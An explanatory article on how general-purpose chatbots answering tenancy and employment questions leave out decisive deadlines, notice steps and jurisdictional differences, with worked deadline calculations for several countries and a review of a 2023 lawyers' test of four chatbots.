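# Missing deadline, jurisdiction and procedure warnings in chatbots' legal answers

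## How an accurate legal answer can still cost someone their claim

Many people now describe their legal problems to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, either before seeing a lawyer or instead of seeing one. One familiar risk is that the chatbot invents a case or misquotes a statute. It can also state the law correctly but leave out a deadline, a formal step that has to come first, or a difference in the law where the user lives, any of which can decide the dispute.

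In an invented but ordinary case, a worker in the US state of Georgia tells her manager that she is pregnant, and two weeks later her employer, a private company with forty staff, dismisses her. She describes this to a chatbot, mentions that the company has an internal appeal procedure, and asks whether the dismissal was legal. The chatbot replies that federal law forbids an employer of that size to dismiss someone because of pregnancy, that the short gap between her announcement and the dismissal can be evidence of the reason, that she should keep her messages and pay records, and that an internal appeal sometimes settles these disputes without a lawsuit. All four statements are true. She appeals, the company takes seven months to turn her down, and only then does she call a lawyer. By then it is almost certainly too late for her federal claim. A private-sector worker in Georgia generally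 has 180 days from the dismissal to file a charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which she must do before she can sue, and an internal appeal does not extend that deadline.

### The basic terms

The 180 days are a *limitation period*, the time the law allows for starting a claim. After it ends, a court will normally refuse to hear the claim. The period runs from a *starting event*, which here is the dismissal and in an eviction case may be the service of court papers. The charge is a *notice requirement*, a formal communication that someone must give in a set form or within a set time before a later step is valid. All of this depends on the *jurisdiction*, which is the country, state or other area whose law and courts govern the dispute. In many other states, the same worker would have had 300 days.

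An *omission* is a warning that the user's facts called for but the answer did not give. If the worker had written that she filed her charge last week, she would not have needed the 180-day warning, so leaving it out would not have been an omission. A *decisive warning* is one whose absence could by itself lose the user a claim, a defence or a home, as the absence of the 180-day warning could.

Three other things are easy to confuse with an omission, and anyone grading answers has to keep them apart.

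| Type | What the Georgia worker would have read |
|---|---|
| Omitted warning | Nothing about time |
| Wrong warning | "You have one year to file a charge" |
| Generic warning | "Deadlines may apply, so act quickly" |
| Disclaimer | "I am not a lawyer; please consult one" |

Someone checking a chatbot's answer can at least test a warning that is wrong. But a wrong deadline can harm the user whether it is too long or too short. If the real deadline is 180 days, a user who believes she has a year may file too late, and a user who reads "90 days" on day 100 may give up a claim she still has 80 days to file.

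A *generic warning* gives no period, starting event or place. It might prompt a careful user to look up the date, but it applies to nearly every legal claim, and a worker on day 5 would read the same warning as a worker on day 175.

A *disclaimer* is a standard statement that the chatbot is not a lawyer or that the user should consult one. It concerns the chatbot rather than the dispute, so it gives the worker no reason to call a lawyer this month instead of after her appeal. A tester who counts generic warnings and disclaimers as specific warnings will find very few omissions, because chatbots can attach such phrases to any answer.

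### Why checking the facts does not find an omission

A factual check tests whether each statement in an answer is true. The score is the number of true statements divided by the total number of statements. The Georgia answer scores four out of four. Leaving out the deadline doesn't affect the score, because the check counts only the statements the answer makes.

This kind of score rewards leaving information out. Suppose the chatbot has a 70% chance of stating the filing period correctly. If it doesn't mention the period, it is certain to score 100%. If it does, its expected score falls to 4.7 out of 5, or 94%. A developer who tuned a chatbot on this measure alone would teach it to omit any deadline it might get wrong, even when the user badly needed to know that one existed.

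To find an omission, the checker needs a second list, drawn up without looking at the answer. This is the *reference list*: the warnings that lawyers agree an answer to one particular question should contain. For the Georgia worker a short version would have three entries:

- she has 180 days from the dismissal;
- she must file a charge with the agency before she can sue;
- her internal appeal does not pause the deadline.

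The chatbot gave none of them. Its *omission rate*, the share of expected warnings that are absent, is therefore 100% if each entry counts equally, and its factual accuracy is 100% too. (Statisticians will recognise the difference between precision, which concerns how much of what was said is right, and recall, which concerns how much of what should be there is there.)

The answer was arguably inaccurate, because recommending an internal appeal implied that there was time for one. But even a strict fact-checker could catch that implication only by already knowing about the 180 days and how an appeal affects them. The checker would then be working from a reference list, even if nobody had written it down.

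### What a lawyer would have had to mention

Courts have had to decide what a lawyer owes someone who asks one question and never becomes a paying client. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict against a lawyer, Jerre Miller, whom the claimants had consulted once. The jury awarded $610,500 to John Togstad and $39,000 to his wife, Joan.

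John Togstad went into hospital in August 1971 with an aneurysm, a swelling in an artery supplying the brain. The treatment left him unable to speak and severely paralysed in his right arm and leg. About fourteen months later his wife, Joan, met Miller, a lawyer, for 45 minutes to an hour. She brought no records, but Miller asked questions and took notes. By her account, he ended by saying he did not think they had a case but would discuss it with his partner. She waited a few days, heard nothing, and concluded that they had no case. They did not discuss a fee, and Miller never sent a bill.

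She did not consult another lawyer for a year. At the time, Minnesota allowed two years for a medical malpractice claim, so she had roughly ten months left after meeting with Miller. The period had run out by the time she sought a second opinion, according to Quimbee's *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe*, a summary for law students.

Miller remembered the meeting differently. He testified that he had called his view only an opinion, had told Joan Togstad that his firm were not experts in medical malpractice, and had encouraged her to ask another attorney "promptly". She denied that he had disclaimed expertise or urged her to see someone else. Even if the jury had believed his whole account, it would have shown only that he gave her a disclaimer and a generic warning, without mentioning the two-year limit.

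According to Casebriefs' *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe*, the Togstads argued that Miller gave them bad advice on whether they had a claim and failed to mention the time limit. The most damaging evidence on the time limit came from a defence witness, Charles Hvass, the malpractice specialist whom Miller said he had telephoned about the case. Hvass accepted that ordinary care would require a lawyer giving a legal opinion fourteen months after the event to mention the two-year limit. The court held that a jury could reasonably find Miller negligent for not mentioning it. Minnesota firms still routinely send people they turn away what lawyers there call a Togstad letter.

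As a matter of liability, this decision does not carry over very far to software. It is binding only in Minnesota, and it concerns advice from a lawyer. Under the court's test, which the Minnesota State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics* (2015) quotes, a lawyer–client relationship arises when someone seeks and receives legal advice from an attorney in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. A chatbot is not an attorney, and the court in 1980 did not have to consider whether a reasonable person would rely on a program that displays a disclaimer. Miller's silence about the deadline was also only part of the case against him. The Togstads had to show that their medical claim would have succeeded, and a test of chatbot answers does not address that question of loss.

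It carries over better as a description of competent advice. Miller's position was close to a chatbot's. He was dealing with a stranger for free, in a single conversation, with no documents and an incomplete story, and he still should have mentioned the deadline.

### How many malpractice claims come from missed deadlines

Malpractice claims give a rough idea of how often even lawyers miss deadlines. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), a proposal for machine-checked legal reasoning, attributes 28% of malpractice claims and 34% of damages to missed deadlines. Its footnote cites a December 2019 newsletter from the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund. That attribution is unconfirmed, and even if it is correct, the figures would cover only Oregon, where the Fund provides the compulsory first layer of insurance for lawyers in private practice (NWSidebar, *Risk Management by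 the Numbers*, 2020).

Better-documented figures are mostly lower. Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky's *2024 LMICK Annual Claims Report* (2024) compares the insurer's own numbers with those from a 2019 national study by the American Bar Association (ABA). The Missouri Department of Commerce & Insurance's *Legal Malpractice Report* (2023) covers ten years of closed claims (those insurers had paid or otherwise disposed of). Each row below totals the same three errors: getting the deadline wrong or not knowing it, failing to enter it in a calendar, and failing to act on the calendar entry.

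| Data | Share of claims | Share of money paid |
|---|---|---|
| ABA study, 2019 (from Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky) | 16.5% | not given |
| Missouri, 2014–2023 (Missouri Department of Commerce & Insurance) | 16% (226 of 1,377) | 17% |
| Missouri, 2023 only | 26% (27 of 102) | 34% |
| Kentucky, 2021 (Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky) | 9.5% | not given |
| Kentucky, 2022 | 9.2% | not given |
| Kentucky, 2023 | 24.6% | not given |

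Figures for small states can vary sharply from year to year. Kentucky's rise between 2022 and 2023 was only about sixteen matters. In Missouri in 2023, four payments over incorrectly determined deadlines made up $1.28 million of the $4.3 million that insurers paid. Treating that year as typical would give almost the same two figures as Heydari and Leowald's, but about one claim in six is the safer estimate.

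A newer ABA study, covering 2020 to 2023, found that administrative errors had risen to nearly 25% of malpractice claims, according to ALPS Insurance's *How to Safeguard Your Law Practice from Current Malpractice Trends*. Missed deadlines may have risen too, but this figure doesn't measure them separately. Administrative errors also include clerical slips and lost files, and they exclude cases where the lawyer never knew the deadline, which the ABA counts as substantive errors.

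None of these numbers is an estimate of how often chatbots omit a deadline. The ABA's data come only from insurers that chose to take part, and an earlier edition of the study carried a warning that it was not a comprehensive review of all claims (Insurance Journal, 2012). Clients who never discover that a deadline has passed have no reason to sue. The mix of disputes is also different. Labour law accounts for only 40 of Missouri's 1,377 closed claims, and tenancy has no category of its own.

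Lawyers and chatbots also tend to make different kinds of error. Dao (2026), writing for the Oregon fund in *Beyond the Silver Bullet*, observes that most claims arising from the way a practice is run involve a missed date or an unmonitored file rather than ignorance of the law. A chatbot that leaves out a deadline looks more like a lawyer who did not know the deadline or got it wrong, an error that alone makes up 6.6% of claims in the 2019 ABA study and 9% in the Missouri data. The figures do show that deadlines regularly defeat clients' claims even when the people handling them are trained, keep calendars and have a strong financial reason to check, and a tenant or dismissed worker relying on a chatbot has less protection.

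### Who asks chatbots for legal help

JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* is the first large study of public use of chatbots for legal problems, and it comes from the United Kingdom. JUSTICE, a legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. They recruited participants through the online platform Prolific, using quotas to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. In the previous two years, 1,428 participants had had a legal dispute, and 233 of them (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help, information or advice about it. Young people used chatbots most, with 26% of those aged 18 to 24 who had a recent legal problem doing so, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64.

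Seventy-seven of the 233 people shared conversations with the researchers. Consumer disputes, housing problems (deposits, evictions, rent) and employment problems such as dismissal and discrimination were common. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) includes excerpts. One user asked "What do I do if they sack me?" and another, whose landlord was claiming the whole deposit, asked what to do. Neither excerpt contains a question about time limits. People who don't know that a deadline exists can't ask about it, so the chatbot has to mention it unprompted.

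Drafting was among the most frequent uses, ranging from polishing a complaint to writing one from scratch. This matters for test design because a worker who asks for help with an appeal letter needs the warning about the 180-day deadline as much as one who asks about her rights. A chatbot that only drafts the letter won't give that warning.

The study measured how people used the chatbots and did not grade the answers. JUSTICE lists the quality of the answers, and whether people act on them, among the questions for future research. The 77 conversations may not be typical, because users chose to hand them over.

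Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, and chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Another source might well supply the deadline the chatbot left out, if the user reaches it in time. But chatbot users were less likely than non-users to have sought a solicitor's advice on their dispute (33.9% compared with 44.6%), and somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline.

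## Deadlines, notices and local rules that decide tenancy and employment disputes

To warn a user about a deadline they didn't ask about, a chatbot needs to know more than the number of days allowed, and so does the person grading its answer. Most of the difficulty is in working out when the period starts and what stops it. The rules differ between countries and between US states, and in England they changed from one day to the next in autumn 2026.

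### The parts of a deadline

A legal deadline has five parts, and a warning can go wrong on any of them:

- The starting event. For an unfair dismissal claim in England this is usually the last day of the notice period, which may come weeks after the manager breaks the news.
- The length, such as three weeks or 180 days. This is what most people mean by "the deadline".
- The counting rule, which settles whether the first day counts, whether weekends do, and what happens when the last day is a public holiday.
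- Pauses and extensions. Some steps stop the clock, and others that seem as if they ought to, such as an internal appeal, usually don't.
- The consequence of missing it, which ranges from a risk of extra costs to the loss of the claim.

The counting rule is easy to overlook. Section 111 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* sets a period for unfair dismissal claims "beginning with" the day the job ends, so that day counts as the first. Acas, the public body that conciliates workplace disputes in Great Britain, therefore tells workers to add the months in the time limit and then subtract a day. German law leaves the first day out. The Court of Appeal held in *Swainston v Hetton Victory Club* (1983) that an English tribunal deadline does not move if it falls on a Sunday. In Germany, it would move to the next working day.

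### A German deadline worked through

Heydari and Leowald use the calculation of German deadlines as the first example in their proposal for machine-checked legal reasoning, because they regard it as "purely algorithmic". They take four steps from sections 187 to 193 of the German Civil Code: find the first day, find the last day, adjust for months that are too short, and move the deadline if it falls on a weekend or public holiday.

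Section 4 of Germany's Dismissal Protection Act, as reproduced by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit (the federal employment agency), gives an employee three weeks from receiving a written dismissal to bring a claim in the labour court. If a letter dated 1 December 2026 reaches her on Friday 4 December, the three weeks run from 4 December.

Her three weeks begin on Saturday 5 December, the day after she received the letter. Under section 187(1), in the English text given in LawEuro's *Division 4. Periods of time and fixed dates*, the day of an event that happens partway through a day, such as receiving a letter, does not count. Section 187(2) would have included the first day if the period had run from the beginning of that day, as a lease starting on 1 January does.

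The employee's period ends on Friday 25 December. She received the letter on a Friday, and under section 188(2) a period triggered by an event ends on the day that matches the day of the event. The German wording has not changed on this point since a 1956 printing of the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* (1956). Heydari and Leowald summarise the section as ending the period on the day corresponding to the day before the trigger, which would be Thursday 24 December, but that rule applies to periods that start at the beginning of a day. From 5 to 25 December is 21 days, and stopping on the 24th would give her only 20.

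The step for short months has no effect here, but it matters for a one-month period triggered on 31 January, which ends on the last day of February.

*Weekends and holidays.* 25 and 26 December are public holidays and 27 December is a Sunday, so under section 193 she has until the end of Monday 28 December. The paper's summary would have made her deadline 24 December, because Christmas Eve is not a public holiday in Germany.

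An employee who relied on the earlier date would just file early, but one who asked on 27 December would be wrongly told that it was too late to file.

The mistake also shows the limits of some automatic checks. Heydari and Leowald propose a small program that would verify, for every possible input, that the final deadline never falls before the trigger or before the unadjusted date. An answer of 24 December passes both checks. They also propose testing the program against worked examples from legal commentaries, which would probably catch the mistake, and they acknowledge that a program can encode the wrong rule. A reference list can have the same problem, so somebody should calculate each date from the statute itself, even when a good summary is available.

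### England: two time limits in use at once

Before claiming in an employment tribunal, a worker must normally tell Acas that they plan to do so. *Make a claim to an employment tribunal*, the government's guide, lists a few exceptions. Telling Acas is a notice requirement like the Georgia worker's charge, and it is the step the worker has to take within the time limit.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 lengthened the time limit for most employment claims on 1 October 2026. Acas gives the new limit as six months minus one day for problems that happened on or after that date. For earlier problems, the limit is usually three months minus one day, though a few claims, such as equal pay and statutory redundancy pay, already had six months. The limit for breach of contract claims in Scotland did not rise to six months until 9 November 2026.

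For a dismissal, the date that counts is the last day of the notice period, or the day of dismissal if the employer gave no notice. Three workers show the effect:

| What happened | Last day to notify Acas |
|---|---|
| Dismissed without notice on 30 September 2026 | 29 December 2026 |
| Dismissed without notice on 1 October 2026 | 31 March 2027 |
| Given four weeks' notice on 10 September, which ran out on 8 October 2026 | 7 April 2027 |

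The third worker heard the news first but has the latest deadline. A chatbot that asked only when she was told would wrongly apply the old limit to her.

Deadlines are harder to work out when a problem goes on for some time. The time limit for a discrimination claim runs from the most recent act the worker includes in it. But Acas cautions that the three-month limit might apply to a problem that started before 1 October, so a careful adviser would work to the earlier deadline.

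A second change takes effect on 1 January 2027, when the service an employee needs to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim will fall from two years to six months and the limit on compensation will be removed. An employee with fourteen months' service who is dismissed on the spot in December 2026 will, in most cases, be unable to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, even though the time limit for claiming will be six months. If her notice runs out in January, she will be able to bring one. Even a dismissal at the very end of December may qualify, because the test is the "effective date of termination". Peninsula's *Regulations made that will bring unfair dismissal changes into force* explains that this date can fall in January if the employer failed to give the legal minimum notice. Claims for discrimination, or for dismissal because of pregnancy, need no minimum service.

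#### How conciliation moves the date

Notifying Acas in time starts early conciliation, in which a conciliator talks to each side separately. The maximum length has been 12 weeks since 1 December 2025, according to Irwin Mitchell's *1 December 2025*. If they do not settle, Acas issues a certificate, and the worker needs the certificate number for the claim form.

*Early conciliation*, by the law firm Brachers, describes two ways this changes the deadline. The first pauses the time limit during conciliation. If the worker dismissed on 1 October notifies Acas on 2 November and receives her certificate on 30 November, those 28 days do not count, so her deadline moves from 31 March to 28 April 2027.

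The second gives the worker at least one month after the certificate to bring a claim. Suppose the worker dismissed on 30 September waits until 21 December to notify Acas and receives her certificate on 1 March 2027. Her original deadline of 29 December passed during conciliation. Stopping the clock alone would give her until 9 March, but the one-month rule extends this to 1 April.

If she had notified Acas on 30 December, one day late, neither rule would have helped. Conciliation could still go ahead, but Citizens Advice's *Using early conciliation* warns that any tribunal claim after it would be late too. She would need a good reason for the delay, such as a serious illness. Under section 111, a tribunal can accept a late unfair dismissal claim only if it was not reasonably practicable to bring it in time. The Equality Act 2010 is more generous for discrimination claims, allowing a tribunal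 to accept a late claim if it thinks doing so is "just and equitable".

As in Georgia, an internal appeal does not pause the clock, and nor does a grievance or disciplinary procedure.

A chatbot can state the six-month limit correctly and still leave out a much shorter one. Workers dismissed for certain reasons, such as whistleblowing or trade union activity, can apply for interim relief, an order that can keep their pay coming until the tribunal decides the case. The September 2026 version of Acas' *Employment tribunal time limits* gives the limit for applying as seven days. An answer to a worker who writes "they sacked me after I reported the accounts" should mention the seven-day limit first.

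### Germany, Australia and the United States

Germany's three-week deadline for challenging a dismissal in court has applied to all written dismissals since 2004, including those in small firms and during the initial waiting period, according to teaching slides from the University of Göttingen. If the employee misses the deadline, the dismissal counts as valid, whatever was wrong with it. A court can admit a late claim only if the employee took all reasonable care and still could not file on time, and the employee must apply within two weeks of the obstacle ending (Anwaltskanzlei Lenné, *Die Kündigungsschutzklage*).

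Negotiating with the employer does not pause the three-week deadline for a court claim either. Under section 203 of the Civil Code, which LawEuro (2021) gives in English, negotiations suspend an ordinary limitation period, but the three-week deadline is not one. A chatbot could therefore quote section 203 accurately and still mislead a dismissed employee. The employee can also object to the works council within one week, but this does not replace the court claim.

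German law sometimes starts the time limit from a different event. Where an employer needs an authority's consent to a dismissal, as it does for pregnant and severely disabled workers, the time limit runs only from the day the authority tells the employee its decision, according to the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the justice ministry. If the employer does not know that an employee is pregnant, she should tell them within two weeks of receiving the dismissal to keep her special protection, according to Justizportal Niedersachsen's *Merkblatt Kündigungsschutz*, a court leaflet. To claim compensation for discrimination, a claimant must send the employer a written demand within two months under the General Equal Treatment Act, then sue within three months of the demand under the Labour Courts Act.

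In Australia, a dismissed worker has 21 days after the dismissal takes effect to apply to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, under the Fair Work Act 2009. The same deadline applies to a worker who claims the dismissal was discriminatory under the Act's "general protections" provisions. The Commission can extend the deadline only in exceptional circumstances.

Most US states have no general claim for unfair dismissal, so a worker needs a specific ground such as discrimination. The Georgia worker's 180-day deadline becomes 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a law against the same kind of discrimination. For age discrimination, the longer deadline applies only where a state has both a law against it and an agency to enforce that law. Weekends and holidays count, but a deadline that falls on one moves to the next business day. After the Equal Employment Opportunity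 Commission (EEOC) issues a notice of the right to sue, the worker has 90 days to go to court. Federal employees follow a different procedure and have only 45 days to contact a counsellor at their agency. State law may offer more time; California, for instance, allows three years for a complaint to its own Civil Rights Department.

If an employer in each of the four countries dismissed a worker in writing and without notice on Friday 4 December 2026, the German employee would have until 28 December to bring a claim. The Australian employee's 21 days would end on Christmas Day, so the deadline would move to the next working day. The English worker would have until 3 June 2027 to notify Acas. A worker in Georgia would have until 2 June 2027 to file a charge, and one in a US state with the longer limit would have until 30 September 2027. German and Australian workers who relied on an English-language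 answer giving "several months" as a general rule would lose their claims, although the answer would suit the English and American workers.

### Answering an eviction case in four US states

An American tenant facing eviction usually receives two sets of papers. The first is a notice from the landlord, such as California's three-day notice to pay the rent or leave. If the tenant does neither, the landlord can start a court case, and the tenant then receives a summons. The summons has its own deadline for a response, and missing it can lead to a default judgment, in which the landlord wins without a hearing.

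On 1 January 2025, California extended the time a tenant has to answer an eviction suit from five days to ten, not counting Saturdays, Sundays and court holidays (Code of Civil Procedure, section 1167). In New York, a tenant sued for unpaid rent has ten days, including weekends (Real Property Actions and Proceedings Law, section 732). If the landlord claims instead that the tenancy has ended, the court papers give a court date, and the tenant can answer on that day.

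In Florida, a tenant has five days, excluding weekends and legal holidays, to answer an eviction suit, but an answer is not enough. Within the same five days, section 83.60 of the Florida Statutes also requires the tenant to pay into court the rent the landlord claims, or ask the court to decide how much is due. A tenant who does neither gives up every defence except having already paid. In Texas, the tenant does not have to file a written answer, but Rule 510.6 of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure requires the tenant to appear for trial on the date in the court papers. A tenant who doesn't appear can lose even after filing a strong written answer.

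Suppose tenants in the first three states receive court papers by hand on Monday 14 December 2026. The tenant in Florida has until 21 December to respond, the tenant in New York (in a rent case) until 24 December, and the tenant in California until 29 December. Under California's old rule, the last day would have been 21 December.

### A notice before withholding rent

Tenants with a broken boiler or a leaking roof often ask whether they can stop paying rent. In Florida, a tenant can defend an eviction case on the ground that the landlord failed to maintain the home. Under section 83.60, the tenant must first have given the landlord written notice specifying the problem and saying that they intend not to pay rent because of it, and seven days must have passed since the landlord received the notice.

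An ordinary repair request does not meet that condition, because it doesn't mention the rent. A text message saying "I'm not paying until this is fixed" also fails if the tenant sends it after the rent was due and the landlord files before the seven days are up. The tenant also needs to have kept the money, because once there is a court case, they have five days to pay it into court. The answer "yes, you may be able to withhold rent for serious defects" would be true in Florida, but a tenant who followed it without being warned about the notice and the payment into court could lose the home.

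### Landlords' notices in England since May 2026

Until 30 April 2026, a private landlord in England could end most tenancies without giving a reason by serving a "section 21" notice of at least two months. The Renters' Rights Act 2025 abolished these notices from 1 May 2026. A private landlord who wants a tenant to leave must now serve a notice under section 8 of the Housing Act 1988, in the official form, and rely on one of the legal grounds.

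The length of the notice depends on the ground. A landlord who wants to sell or move in must give four months' notice and cannot use either ground to remove a tenant during the first year of the tenancy. For serious rent arrears, which now means at least three months' rent, the notice is four weeks. For antisocial behaviour, the landlord can go to court immediately after serving notice.

A landlord who had served a valid section 21 notice before 1 May 2026 could still use it after that date, but had to start the court case by 31 July 2026 at the latest. If a tenant asks in December 2026 about a section 21 notice served that April, the answer depends on whether the landlord went to court in time. If not, the notice no longer has any effect.

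None of these notices ends the tenant's right to live in the home on the day it expires. The landlord still needs a court order, and only court officers can carry out the eviction. A tenant who moves out by the date in the notice may give up a home that a court would have let them keep. Once the landlord sues on a section 8 notice, the tenant has 14 days to file a defence. A tenant in England who misses that deadline can still take part in the hearing and mainly risks an order for costs, which is a much better position than that of a tenant who misses the deadline in Florida.

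### The rules side by side

The last column gives the date of the legal text or guidance behind each row. Several rows reflect the law in 2025, so a tester should read the current official text before using those rows.

| Place and dispute | What the person must do, and when | Counted from | Official source | Date of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England: dismissal or discrimination | Notify Acas within 6 months minus 1 day (usually 3 months for problems before 1 October 2026) | End of notice period, or dismissal without notice; latest act of discrimination | Acas | 18 November 2026 |
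| England: interim relief | Apply to the tribunal within 7 days | End of the job | Acas | 20 September 2026 |
| Germany: written dismissal | Sue within 3 weeks | Receiving the notice | Dismissal Protection Act, s. 4 | 2025 |
| Germany: discrimination | Demand compensation in writing within 2 months, then sue within 3 | Learning of the treatment; then the demand | General Equal Treatment Act, s. 15; Labour Courts Act, s. 61b | 2025 |
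| Australia: dismissal | Apply within 21 days | Dismissal taking effect | Fair Work Act 2009, ss. 366 and 394 | 2025 |
| United States: discrimination | File a charge within 180 or 300 days | The discriminatory act | EEOC | 2025 |
| California: eviction case | Answer within 10 court days | Service of court papers | Code of Civil Procedure, s. 1167 | 2025 |
| New York: eviction for unpaid rent | Answer within 10 days | Service of court papers | Real Property Actions and Proceedings Law, s. 732 | 2025 |
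| Florida: eviction case | Answer and pay rent into court within 5 working days | Service of court papers | Florida Statutes, s. 83.60 | 2025 |
| Florida: withholding rent | Give written notice and wait 7 days | Delivery to the landlord | Florida Statutes, s. 83.60 | 2025 |
| Texas: eviction case | Appear at trial | Date in the court papers | Rules of Civil Procedure, rule 510.6 | 2025 |
| England: private landlord's notice | Landlord gives 4 weeks (arrears) or 4 months (sale or moving in) | Service of the notice | Housing Act 1988, s. 8, as amended by the Renters' Rights Act 2025 | Act as passed in 2025, in force 1 May 2026 |

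### Which missing facts change the warning

The user's location matters most, and users often state it too broadly. "I'm in the US" is not enough for a tenant facing eviction, because local rules range from five working days to answer to a trial date with no answer period. "I'm in the UK" is nearly precise enough for a dismissal, since the same tribunal time limits cover England, Wales and Scotland, though Scottish contract claims have a separate start date and Northern Ireland has separate law. It is too broad for a tenancy dispute, because Wales and Scotland have their own tenancy laws and section 8 notices apply only in England.

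The date can matter as much as the place. In the table of English workers, a one-day difference in the dismissal date moved the deadline by three months. The chatbot also needs the date of the right event. A German employee who gives the date printed on the dismissal letter has given the wrong date, as has an English worker who gives the day she heard she was dismissed.

The type of claim is often the hardest fact for users to supply, because they describe what happened and leave the chatbot to work out the legal category. In England, "They let me go after I complained" could describe an ordinary unfair dismissal, which has a six-month time limit and currently requires two years' service. It could also describe a whistleblowing claim, which has no minimum service requirement but is subject to the seven-day limit for interim relief. A New York tenant who writes "my landlord is taking me to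 court" has ten days to answer if the case is about rent, but is given a court date instead if it is about something else.

Tenants also leave out which document they received. In California, a tenant with a three-day notice still has time to pay, while one with a summons has ten court days to answer and may not be able to stop the case by paying the landlord directly.

A chatbot that lacks a relevant fact, such as the date a job ended, can still give a useful and specific warning if the rule has only two branches. It can state both in one sentence and let the user choose which applies: "If your job ended before 1 October 2026 you usually have three months minus a day to contact Acas; if later, six."

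### How a correct answer goes out of date

On 20 September 2026, Acas correctly gave the limit for most tribunal claims as three months minus a day and noted that it would change in October. The official text of section 111, in the version dated 10 September, also gave three months. A chatbot that learned the figure from the Acas page, or from one of the many older pages, could repeat it in December and be wrong for any dismissal since 1 October.

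Announcements about future law go out of date even faster. In April 2026, the government's timetable for these reforms, the *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026), listed new protections against "fire and rehire" (dismissing staff and taking them back on worse terms) for January 2027. By late November, Acas gave the date as March 2027, and the duty to tell workers about their right to join a union had slipped from October 2026 to January 2027. In its September *Implementation timetable for the Employment Rights Act 2025*, Legal Choices expected the limit for contract claims to stay at three months. Acas now gives six months, as does *Employment Tribunal Time Limits to Increase* by Thompsons, a law firm that acts for trade unions. A tester who had copied any of the earlier dates or the three-month limit into a reference list would later have marked correct answers wrong.

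Translations can also be out of date. Gesetze im Internet, the German government's website for federal law, warns that its English version of the Civil Code may be behind the German text. The translation includes amendments only up to August 2021.

When the law lengthens a deadline, a chatbot answer based on the old law gives a date that is too early. Someone dismissed without notice on 1 October 2026 who asks a chatbot on 5 January 2027 might read that time ran out on 31 December, even though nearly three months remain. A tenant in California could read on the seventh court day that the five-day deadline has passed, and so not file an answer while there is still time. No court or agency would learn of either mistake. Outdated answers about section 21 can persuade a tenant in England to leave because of a notice that has no legal force.

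The next change takes effect in less than a month, on 1 January 2027. For ordinary unfair dismissal, "You need two years' service" is correct for an English worker whose job ends on 31 December 2026 but wrong for a colleague with a year's service whose notice runs out the next day. Both might ask the same question in the same week, so the reference list for that question has to specify the date the job ended as well as the date of the answer.

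## What lawyers found missing when they reviewed chatbot answers

Lawyers have been reviewing chatbots' legal answers since early 2023, but nearly all of them have described what was missing without counting it. A search in late 2026 found no study that counts missing deadlines in tenancy or employment answers. The closest is a 2023 test in which two lawyers at a UK university asked four chatbots a single question about a pregnancy dismissal. Later studies are much larger, but they measure other things, such as how often a chatbot gives legal advice, and their headline figures are easy to mistake for omission rates.

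### One dismissal question and four chatbots

Ryan and Hardie, in *ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?* (2024), tested four chatbots on six common problems that people bring to the Open University's free online law clinic, where both supervise cases. They wrote one question about each problem, in the words of someone with no legal knowledge, and asked three in May 2023 and three that October. The chatbots were ChatGPT 3.5 (free), ChatGPT 4 (paid), Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard. Where necessary, they then asked whether any English law covered the problem.

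For each question, Ryan and Hardie listed what they expected a good answer to contain. In the employment question, which was similar to the Georgia worker's, a user who had lost her job the month before because she was pregnant asked if she could challenge the dismissal. The two lawyers expected the answer to mention automatic unfair dismissal, the three-month time limit that then applied, and the need to go to Acas for early conciliation first.

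| Chatbot | Three-month limit | Acas conciliation | Score for next steps (out of 5) | Total score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | Missing | Missing | 3 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 4 | Given after the follow-up | Given after the follow-up | 4 | 9 |
| Bing | Missing | Missing | 2 | 3 |
| Bard | Missing | Missing | 1 | 2 |

Ryan and Hardie did not calculate an omission rate, but one can be worked out from their account. Each of the four chatbots should have given two warnings, and only two of those eight appeared, so the rate is 75% if each warning counts equally. Counting only the first answers, it is 100%, because ChatGPT 4 began with American law. These figures cover one question and models that their makers replaced long ago, so they are very weak evidence about a chatbot in December 2026. The correct answer has also changed, since a woman dismissed last month would now have six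 months minus a day to claim.

The scores are more useful to someone designing a test. ChatGPT 3.5 got three out of five for the clarity of its next steps, although they mentioned neither the deadline nor Acas. A user who followed them carefully could have lost her claim. Ryan and Hardie were marking several qualities, including whether the advice was practical and whether a non-lawyer could follow it, and a decent mark on those can hide the fact that a decisive warning is missing.

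The chatbots did much better on a different time limit. One question came from someone who had bought a necklace online the month before, received it the next day, and wanted to return it because it was cheaper elsewhere. All four chatbots mentioned the right to cancel within 14 days of delivery, and Bing did so in its first answer. The 14 days had probably passed, but Ryan and Hardie do not report whether any of the chatbots pointed this out. The 14-day limit may be hard to leave out because it is part of the right itself, whereas a chatbot can explain the law on pregnancy dismissals at length without mentioning tribunal time limits, but two questions are too few to confirm this.

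ChatGPT 4 explained no-fault divorce accurately but left out the rule that a couple must have been married for at least a year before applying. The answer still scored four out of five for accuracy.

Of the first 24 answers, ten were too general to be useful, six were wrong in law, five applied the wrong country's law and only three were correct. Ryan and Hardie add in *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, their summary for general readers, that an answer often gave no sign that it was based on American law. By October 2023, both versions of ChatGPT were including a note that the law depends on where the user lives, though not in every answer. Five of ChatGPT 4's six answers referred to "the law of the UK", a phrase that ignores the differences between the law in England and in Scotland. Those differences would matter a good deal in a tenancy dispute, but the study did not test landlord and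 tenant law, as its housing question was about a neighbour's noisy party.

According to the same summary, all the chatbots told users that giving legal advice was not their function and recommended professional help. But Ryan and Hardie note in the full study that they had to ask the chatbots directly whether they gave legal advice, and that a user who did not ask might assume the answers were safe to rely on.

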